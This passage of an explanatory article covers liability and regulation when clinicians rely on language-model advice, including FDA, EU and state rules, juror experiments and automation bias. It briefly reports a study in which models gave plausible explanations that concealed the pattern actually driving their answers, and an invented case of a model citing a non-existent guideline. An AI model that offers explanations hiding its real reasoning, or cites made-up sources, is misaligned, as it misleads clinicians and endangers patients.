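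The change makes sense, since adding bad options to a list would not help anyone. But in practice, the developer or the software will often decide that only one option is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The example doesn't list the patient's other medicines as an input, so a program that used only the listed inputs could recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient on warfarin. The clinician would see no second option that might lead them to question the recommendation.

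The test also depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, not on what clinicians do with it. A product that displays its sources can meet the fourth criterion even if no doctor ever opens them. The law exempts the developer from FDA review because a clinician can check, but only the clinician's professional duties require anyone to do so.

### Can a language model meet the test?

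What a clinician must check depends partly on what counts as the "basis" for a recommendation, which could mean the medical evidence that supports it. If a model's output includes the claim that an antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, along with the relevant passage from the drug's label, the clinician can confirm this by reading the passage. The clinician hardly needs to know how the model produced the claim, just as a doctor can check a colleague's tip without knowing where the colleague heard it.

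But "basis" could also mean whatever led the software to produce this answer for this patient. The FDA seems to want some of that too, since it says clinicians should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. One of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because it does not reveal the key variables behind its recommendations.

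A language model will list its key variables when asked, but that list is also generated text and may not be accurate. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which models received sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, followed by a new question. The models often switched to A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are several generations old, but a clinician who reads a fluent explanation from a newer one still can't tell from the text alone whether it describes what produced the answer.

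Separate techniques for explaining AI systems have a related problem. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) note in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that an explanation added afterwards only approximates what an opaque system did, and can mislead. They also cite evidence that doctors cannot always use these explanations effectively.

Citations are easier to check than reasons, but they don't always support what the model says. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) compared models' medical answers with the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were not supported by its sources. Current models may do better. Even when a link is genuine, a clinician still has to read the source to see whether it supports the advice, much as a lawyer has to read a real case to see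 whether it supports the argument.

A language model can therefore probably meet the fourth criterion when it answers a narrow question from an authoritative source and shows the relevant passage. It will have difficulty doing so when it ranks six treatments or proposes a diagnosis from a long history, because the clinician can confirm each fact in the answer and still not know why the model ranked one option above another or left another out. Developers of general-purpose chatbots also can't easily describe the intended patients or summarise the validation, because their products answer questions about everything.

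By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around" the regulated area, for example by sticking to administrative work or following up on established guidelines. A clinician who consults a language model today should assume that the FDA has not tested it for that purpose.

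### The FDA's inquiry into generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper proposes no rules. The agency describes it as a way to gather early input, not as draft guidance or a change of policy.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests judging risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The warfarin question would score low for autonomy, because the model only answers, but high for consequences, because the patient could bleed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not say which generative AI functions are devices. That is the most important question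 for the chat tools clinicians already use.

The FDA's ideas about testing are more developed. Generative AI has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the FDA is considering a "competency-based assessment", modelled on the exams, supervision and public reporting used for doctors. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Clinicians would then be using products whose weaknesses were still being discovered, so their own checks would matter more.

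Many products run on a model that another company built and can update. The FDA would hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in the underlying model. A doctor who tested a tool in January may be using a different model in June without knowing it.

*GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments. Some came from groups representing healthcare providers. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, these groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is reasonable for a tool's general accuracy, which no individual doctor can measure, but it does not help when nobody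 has entered a relevant fact about a particular patient. Covington thinks formal policy could take several months or years.

### Human oversight in the EU

Under EU device law, by contrast, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device that needs an outside assessment, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight of them.

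Most of Article 14 applies to the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

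Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital or clinic, to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital would seem to breach this rule if it appointed a junior doctor who needed a consultant's permission to reject a recommendation, because that doctor would lack authority.

As Giorgetti and colleagues complain, Article 14 gives little guidance on how to carry out the oversight. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate system, turns its doctors into "controllers" who approve or flag the output, and gives each of them more patients because reviewing is faster than a full assessment. The doctors end up accepting whatever the system suggests. Training them about automation bias would make them aware of it but would not give them time to counter it. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time, though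 the Act does not specify this.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The deadline is now 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that the Act lists separately, such as those used in hiring. Cooley also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may matter to public hospitals.

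The rules for devices could change again before then. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess such devices, says the AI Act's requirements currently apply to medical devices directly. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

A general-purpose chatbot that its developer doesn't intend for medical use may fall outside both sets of rules. If a clinician in Paris asks one the warfarin question, Article 14 may not protect the patient, even in 2028 or later.

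### State laws on review and disclosure

Several US states now require a licensed human to review or make certain decisions. These laws are narrower than their publicity suggests, and most would not apply to a doctor who asks a model about two drugs.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates health insurers' decisions, not the clinician's choice of treatment. An insurer may use AI when it reviews requests for care, but only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. If the clinician chose a more expensive antibiotic and the insurer refused to pay for it on that ground, such a professional would have to make that decision.

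Another California law that took effect at the same time, AB 3030, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to include a disclosure in any message to a patient about their clinical information that generative AI wrote, along with instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. A clinic that wants to avoid the disclosure therefore has a reason to count a quick glance as a review, and the law doesn't specify how careful the review must be.

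Illinois went further in August 2025, but only for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but it may help produce a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves the plan. Companies may not offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

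A Texas law, SB 1188, comes closest to the warfarin case. Since September 2025, it has required practitioners who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's medical record to tell the patient. They must also review any records created with AI to the standard the Texas Medical Board sets for medical records. Even this rule concerns the accuracy of records more than the soundness of the advice, which it leaves to the ordinary standard of care.

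### The warfarin question

In the invented case, the model wrongly cleared trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin with a urinary infection, citing a guideline that does not exist. Searching for the guideline will expose the false citation but won't show whether the two drugs interact. A real guideline on urinary infections might not settle this either, because it could leave out warfarin even though the interaction exists. The clinician needs a source that would list any interaction, such as the drug's current label or a maintained interaction database. Either would warn that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute, because it may repeat the mistake or change its answer for no good reason.

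The clinician then has to ask the patient whether they still take warfarin, at what dose, and when they last had an INR (the blood test that shows how strongly warfarin is working). The clinician also has to ask about other medicines, including those bought without a prescription, and about allergies, signs of bleeding, fever and back pain. Fever or back pain may mean that the infection has reached the kidneys, and nitrofurantoin, a common alternative, treats bladder infections but not kidney infections. It is also unsuitable for patients whose kidneys work poorly.

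These questions would also protect a patient whose chart summary left out their warfarin. A clinician working from that summary would have had no reason to ask the model about an interaction, so checking the model's answers would not have revealed the problem.

If the clinician decides the patient needs trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole anyway, they should arrange an early INR test, consider changing the warfarin dose, and tell the patient which signs of bleeding to report. The clinician and the patient still make the choice, and a warning on a label doesn't always rule a drug out.

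The record can be brief. It might state that the clinician asked a named AI tool about the interaction, could not find the guideline the tool cited, checked the drug's label, and prescribed nitrofurantoin because of the bleeding risk. It should also include the kidney function result and the advice given to the patient. That covers what the FSMB wants documented, including the reason for rejecting the model's answer. Whether the clinic should also keep the conversation is a separate question.

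A clinician can look up a known interaction between two named drugs in the label or a database in about a minute, and gains almost nothing by asking a model first. A model is more useful when the clinician does not yet know what to look up, as with a patient who takes eleven medicines and has a new symptom that any of them might explain. The clinician can then check the model's suggestions one at a time, but still needs to consider causes that it did not suggest.

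## Who is liable when AI-assisted advice causes harm?

Suppose the clinician had believed the model and prescribed the antibiotic, and the patient had ended up in hospital with a serious bleed. The patient could sue for negligence. In US and English law, the patient would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than the law requires, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Negligence by a professional is usually called malpractice. A malpractice claim is separate from court sanctions and licensing discipline, which punish the professional but rarely compensate the client or patient.

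The patient could sue the clinician, the hospital that supplied the model, the company that developed it, or all three. The same four steps apply to each defendant, but the patient would have to prove different facts.

| Step | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Arises from treating the patient | Arises from running the service the patient uses | Open to dispute, because the patient never dealt with the company |
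| Breach | Did not check the label or an interaction database | Bought the tool untested, or left clinicians no time to check | Sold a tool that it should have known gave wrong answers about common drugs |
| Causation | With a safer drug or closer monitoring, the patient would not have bled | Testing or more time would have exposed the error | The clinician relied on the answer, as the developer could have foreseen |
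| Harm | The bleed, the hospital stay and lost earnings | The same | The same |

### The professional

A clinician owes a duty to every patient they treat, so the dispute is usually about whether they breached it. The court will ask, usually with the help of medical experts, whether a reasonably careful clinician would have prescribed this drug to this patient without extra precautions. Whether the clinician used a model is unlikely to matter much. The label warns of the interaction, so the clinician would find the prescription very hard to defend. If neither the label nor the textbooks had mentioned the interaction, the clinician might have been wrong without being negligent.

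A careless clinician can still avoid liability if the carelessness did not cause the harm. For example, if the patient's INR was normal when they bled, the cause may have been an ulcer that would have bled anyway.

Clients who sue their lawyers generally have to prove a "case within a case". The New York client would have to show that the city was at fault for the broken steps and would have paid damages if the notice had arrived on time. Otherwise the missed deadline cost them no money. The lawyer may also be able to fix the mistake, because a New York court can allow a late notice if the lawyer applies within a year and 90 days of the accident.

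Courts may treat a professional conduct rule as evidence of the standard of care, although breaking the rule is not malpractice in itself. A client's expert witness could therefore cite ABA Formal Opinion 512 to explain what a careful lawyer does with a model's output.

By early December 2026, no US or English court appears to have published a judgment on whether a clinician was negligent for following or rejecting a language model's advice. The same seems true of lawyers who passed a model's wrong advice to a client, though courts have issued many sanctions for invented citations. People may still have been harmed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) points out that most medical malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, and the rest take years.

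### The hospital and the developer

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence. But many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, and the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was negligent. US courts have long accepted such claims over poor staffing and unsafe equipment. A hospital that ignored staff reports of wrong answers from a language model, or booked so many appointments that nobody had time to check its output, could face a similar claim.

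Claims against developers are harder. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how a product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. Many US states require an alternative design in design-defect claims. A patient probably can't say how the developer should have trained the model, but could more easily argue that the software should have checked the drug names against an interaction database before answering.

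The clinician's failure to catch an error isn't a complete defence for the developer, because one person's foreseeable carelessness doesn't normally excuse another's, and developers know that busy people skip checks. But for prescription drugs and many medical devices, US courts apply the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer might argue that it meets this duty with a notice telling clinicians to verify every answer. Courts have yet to settle whether the rule covers language models. Even if it does, a notice that appears under every answer is a weak warning, because it doesn't help clinicians tell which answers are dangerous.

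### Blame for following, blame for overriding

A clinician who disagrees with a model can be sued whether they follow it or override it. If they follow it and it is wrong, the patient's lawyer will argue that a careful doctor would have noticed the error. If they override it and it was right, the lawyer can show the jury that the correct answer was on the screen. The clinician has to choose without knowing whether the model is right, and the jury hears about the choice only after someone has been harmed.

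Legal scholars first worried mainly about the danger of following AI advice. In 2019, Nicholson Price and colleagues argued in JAMA that negligence law favours doctors who stick to standard care. The safest way for doctors to use AI would then be to confirm what they already planned to do, which would waste any advice that improved on standard practice. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and his colleagues also urged doctors to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it.

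Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor could be negligent for not consulting a model. The AMA already treats liability for not using AI, like liability for using it, as a matter for state policy.

### Experiments with jurors and doctors

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested Price's prediction on the kinds of people who judge malpractice cases. Participants read about Ella, a fictional patient with ovarian cancer, whose doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the four versions.

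In every version, the doctor's decision harmed Ella, so only breach was left to decide. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the United States, lay jurors commonly decide whether a doctor was negligent. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive, and the German physicians are the closest match to those experts.

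| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published article gives the third figure for German physicians as 60.07, which must be a misprint.)

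All three groups rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. For nonstandard advice, no group's ratings differed significantly between accepting and rejecting it. So the study doesn't support the fear that a doctor takes a special legal risk by following unusual advice from an AI.

When doctors gave the same dose, US adults rated them 0.42 points higher if the AI had agreed, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. For German physicians, the AI's agreement made little difference to the rating of the standard dose but raised that of the nonstandard dose by 0.76 points. The AI's recommendation worked much like a second opinion from a colleague. It made unusual treatment easier to defend, at least for the US adults and the German physicians, but a doctor who gave ordinary treatment against its advice lost some of the credit that such treatment usually earns.

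Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed the lay participants in 2023 and the physicians in 2023 and 2024, so the data are fairly old for this subject. Far fewer people had used a capable model then. They also excluded nearly half of the US adults who took part, for failing attention checks or not finishing. The finding of "no difference" is least certain for the physicians, because their data are compatible with an advantage of up to about two-thirds of a point for accepting nonstandard advice, which is nearly as large as the gap for standard advice. Every average in the table is above the midpoint of the scale, so it is hard to say how many of these doctors would have lost.

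In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 participants to judge two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not.

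An AI that agrees with the radiologist therefore seems to offer little legal protection, while one that correctly disagrees does serious harm to the radiologist's case. If the participants were evenly split among the five versions of the story, each group had about 270 people. With groups of that size, the six-point gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the jump to nearly 75% could not.

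Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologists' defense. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, some participants were also told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it marks as clear that do contain a problem. Only a third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who were not told. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI is always right. Hospitals therefore have a good legal reason to keep records of error rates, as well as clinical ones.

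In March 2026 the same team published a follow-up in Nature Health, using the brain-bleed case. This time the AI always flagged the scan correctly, and the radiologist always concluded that there was no bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one scenario the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. In an earlier version of the article, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found against the radiologist who read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) found against the one who read it twice.

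The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions. Participants may have credited the radiologist who read the scan twice for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because that radiologist did both. More than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who read the scan twice. Grayson Baird, a co-author, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests for patients.

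### From scans to language models

These experiments all involved specialised systems, and the two radiology studies involved AI that reads images. Jurors' reaction probably carries over to language models, since they may be just as unforgiving when the right answer appeared in a chat window as when it appeared on a scan.

But an image-reading system examines the same scan as the radiologist, whereas a language model has only what somebody typed or the software retrieved. A clinician might reasonably reject a model's correct answer because it seemed to rest on an incomplete history. The clinician may also have asked the model twice and received two different answers, so it would be inaccurate to say simply that the AI disagreed.

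The error-rate defence is also harder to use. A hospital can measure how often a system misses brain bleeds, but nobody has a comparable figure for a general-purpose model answering this question about this patient. A general benchmark score would be a poor substitute, and a high one might even hurt the clinician's case.

A language model also gives reasons for its advice. If it correctly explained why a drug was dangerous, jurors may judge a clinician more harshly for ignoring the explanation than for ignoring a coloured box on a scan. If the advice was wrong but persuasive, they may be more forgiving of a clinician who accepted it. The radiology studies can't settle this because their AI offered only a flag, without an explanation. The Ella experiment is somewhat closer because its AI recommended a treatment, but the AI was an established hospital system, not a chatbot the doctor had chosen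 to consult.

None of the experiments involved lawyers. Participants also read short summaries on their own, while real jurors listen to competing experts and then argue with one another. The percentages are best read as evidence that the AI's advice changes how people assign blame, not as a forecast of how often doctors will lose in court.

### The heart-screening case

In an Alabama case involving medical software, a patient's family sued everybody involved. The software was not a language model, but the dispute over who interprets the output would be much the same for one. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That was only one of the reasons given in the judgment, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia, 2023).

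Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in August 2015, some months after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, where employees entered them into software that marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. It listed the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's heart as normal, and according to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had a clean bill of health. He died that October of a different congenital heart condition from his father's.

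His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. HeartWise compared its programme to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. Its licence said that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care."

The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the negligence allegations against HeartWise, partly because the licence made the doctors responsible for interpreting the results. But the court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the software's rules. Sampson's widow had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. Her complaint also did not allege that HeartWise designed the programme negligently. Her own cardiology expert said he was not criticising HeartWise, because the programme was meant for people in their fifties and the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old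 through it. The court also held that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

HeartWise stayed in the case, however, because the court revived the fraud allegations over its advertising. The court reasoned that a jury could find that Sampson had relied on the company's website when he chose the clinic. HeartWise had also promised in a brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the programme did not diagnose. The court also revived the negligence allegations against the clinic and the doctors, but only because these defendants had never asked the lower court for a dismissal. It did not decide whether anybody had been careless or whether the advertising was false.

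The judgment gives some support to a language model developer whose contract leaves interpretation to the professional, but it helps less when the model itself makes the mistake. In the warfarin case, the model stated something false about two named drugs, which is closer to an inaccurate rule in the software than to a doctor misreading a report. The patient's lawyer would plead the error specifically and find an expert to support the claim, and the licence might then matter much less.

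### Who should pay?

The AMA has been trying to move more of this liability away from doctors. In 2025 it asked the federal government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors, saying that this liability made doctors hesitant to adopt the technology. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA published a more detailed framework on 29 October 2026. The framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the argument that doctors should not be responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when they do not control how others build and deploy it.

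*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the AMA's guiding principle is to hold accountable the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. This is sensible, but in the warfarin case it makes the doctor accountable, because the doctor could have checked the label before prescribing. If the model had instead left warfarin out of a summary of a long chart, the principle would favour the doctor, because the developer and the hospital could have tested the summaries and the doctor would have had no obvious reason to suspect an omission.

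Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. When an organisation requires doctors to use a particular AI product, the AMA wants the hospital, insurer or vendor to be held responsible for harmful errors.

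The protection depends on what "as intended" means. If the developer's instructions tell doctors to verify every answer, a doctor who doesn't verify one has arguably not used the product as intended, and the protection disappears in just the cases that lead to lawsuits. A legislature that wanted to protect doctors would have to say how much checking it expects of them, instead of leaving this to the developer's instructions.

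The proposal could also leave some patients worse off. A patient who can no longer sue the doctor must prove a claim against the developer, which is difficult for the reasons Cohen describes. Compulsory insurance doesn't remove this difficulty, because it only ensures that a company found liable can pay. The AMA's plan is fair to patients only if the new laws also make it easier to prove a claim against the developer.

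Medical regulators place more responsibility on the doctor. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, complained to Law360 that the FSMB's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Cohen said the principles' heavy emphasis on physicians surprised him, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI badly. State medical boards do not award damages, but a patient's lawyer could quote the FSMB's principles in court.

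Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, and provider groups told the FDA much the same. For now, hospitals and their clinicians carry most of the risk. Brian Anderson, who runs the industry group Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that providers are the liable party in most US states. He also described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Agents make the question more urgent because they can act without waiting for a clinician.

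AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Although this position is about regulation, it also affects liability, because monitoring records are some of the best evidence a patient could have that a company knew about an error and did not fix it.

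### Contracts and insurance

Contracts already determine who bears much of the cost. The most important term is the indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Suppose a patient wins $800,000 and the court finds the hospital and the developer equally at fault. Each would normally end up paying $400,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full $800,000.

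Liability caps have a similar effect. A contract might limit the developer's total liability to one year's fees. If those fees were $60,000 and the patient collected all the damages from the hospital, the hospital could recover at most $60,000 from the developer and would have to pay the remaining $740,000 itself.

The patient did not sign this contract, so it doesn't normally reduce what they can claim. It can still cause delay, because the parties may blame one another and then sue over the indemnity, as Cohen told Medical Brief. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework targets indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts. A large hospital system can negotiate such terms. A sole practitioner who signs up for a chatbot online usually has to accept the standard ones, which tend to disclaim responsibility for the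 output's accuracy.

Lawyers cannot pass the risk on to their clients in the same way. Under the ABA's Model Rules, a lawyer may not limit malpractice liability to a client in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. A law firm may therefore be fully liable to its client for an error but able to recover almost nothing from the developer.

Malpractice insurance covers some of this gap. A typical policy covers negligent professional services, so a lawyer who missed the 90-day notice after asking a model would probably be covered, as if they had misread a book. But policies often exclude fines and court sanctions, and some insurers now want to exclude AI as well. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies, which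 are separate from malpractice policies. A clinic or law firm that relies on both should check whether a claim could be covered by neither.

Even insured doctors have reasons to avoid a claim. US insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national data bank, which hospitals consult before they let the doctor practise there. A doctor may therefore order a precautionary test or agree with the model to avoid a small risk of a lawsuit, even if the insurer would pay the entire bill.

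A few developers have started to insure themselves. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription renewals, has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. He thinks more technology companies may come to accept some liability, especially for systems that act partly on their own. An insurer that covers the model directly would also have a financial reason to find out how often the model is wrong.

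### Product liability in the EU

The European Union is about to make some claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their injury, but they do not have to prove that the developer was careless.

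The directive also addresses several of the difficulties Cohen describes. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, if the claimant shows that this is likely. Companies cannot exclude their liability to the injured person by contract. A developer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective model misled a clinician who then failed to check the label, the patient could still recover the full amount from the developer, though national law may let the developer seek a contribution from the clinician.

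How far this helps with wrong advice is uncertain, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong answer about warfarin is also just information. The patient would reply that software that generates dangerous answers is defective. The patient seems to have the better argument, since the software's purpose is to produce answers, but the courts have not decided the point.

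The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A client in Paris whose lawyer missed a deadline because of a model would have no claim under it, and would have to sue the lawyer or rely on some other national law. The same is true of a patient who complains that the hospital carelessly used a product that was not defective. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

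## Does professional review catch the model's mistakes?

The conduct rules, the device rules and much of liability law assume that a competent professional who reviews a model's output will usually notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly on doctors, by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and seeing how they respond. Doctors miss many of the errors. They also reject a good deal of correct advice, which can do as much damage.

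### Bad advice and missing advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should reject it, is much older than language models. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, mentions a study of software that reads heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

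The bias can cause two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a clinician prescribes the antibiotic because the model reported no interaction with warfarin. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as with the chart summary that left out the warfarin.

A clinician can catch a wrong suggestion by checking what is on the screen, but has to go back to the patient or the full chart to catch an omission. Omissions are also harder to study. Most experiments plant wrong suggestions, which are easy to count, so there is less evidence on how often professionals notice what a model left out.

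### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer notices and corrects. Let f be the wrongful override rate, the share of right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

After review, two groups of errors remain. The reviewer has missed some of the model's wrong answers, which contributes p(1 − d), and has spoiled some of its right answers, which contributes (1 − p)f. So:

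final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate would be p. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer removes more errors than they add, which means pd must be larger than (1 − p)f. Here are two invented cases, worked out for 1,000 answers.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's error rate (p) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrongful override rate (f) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
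| Wrong answers before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong answers the reviewer misses | 40 | 12 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 18 | about 20 |
| Final error rate | 0.058 | 0.032 |

Review cuts the weaker model's error rate from 10% to 5.8% but raises the stronger model's from 2% to 3.2%. The stronger model's rate rises mainly because, in every 1,000 answers, the reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the 980 right ones and has only 20 wrong ones to catch. Even if the second reviewer caught 60% of the errors, as the first does, instead of 40%, the final rate would be 2.8%. At 40% detection, review leaves the error rate unchanged when the model is wrong about 4.8% of the time.

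The formula counts every error equally, which is often unreasonable. In the second case, the reviewer removes 8 errors and adds about 20. Review would still be worthwhile if the removed errors were, on average, more than two and a half times as harmful as the added ones. For example, a doctor's review is useful if it prevents a few fatal doses, even if the doctor sometimes replaces a good antibiotic with a slightly worse one.

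The rates also affect one another. A more suspicious reviewer will probably catch more errors but also reject more good advice, and a reviewer who has seen the model get a hundred answers right may stop looking carefully. The formula compares the reviewed model with the model alone. A clinic may care more about whether its doctors do better with the model than without it, and that comparison can give a different result.

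### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports one of the clearest tests of whether doctors catch a model's mistakes, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

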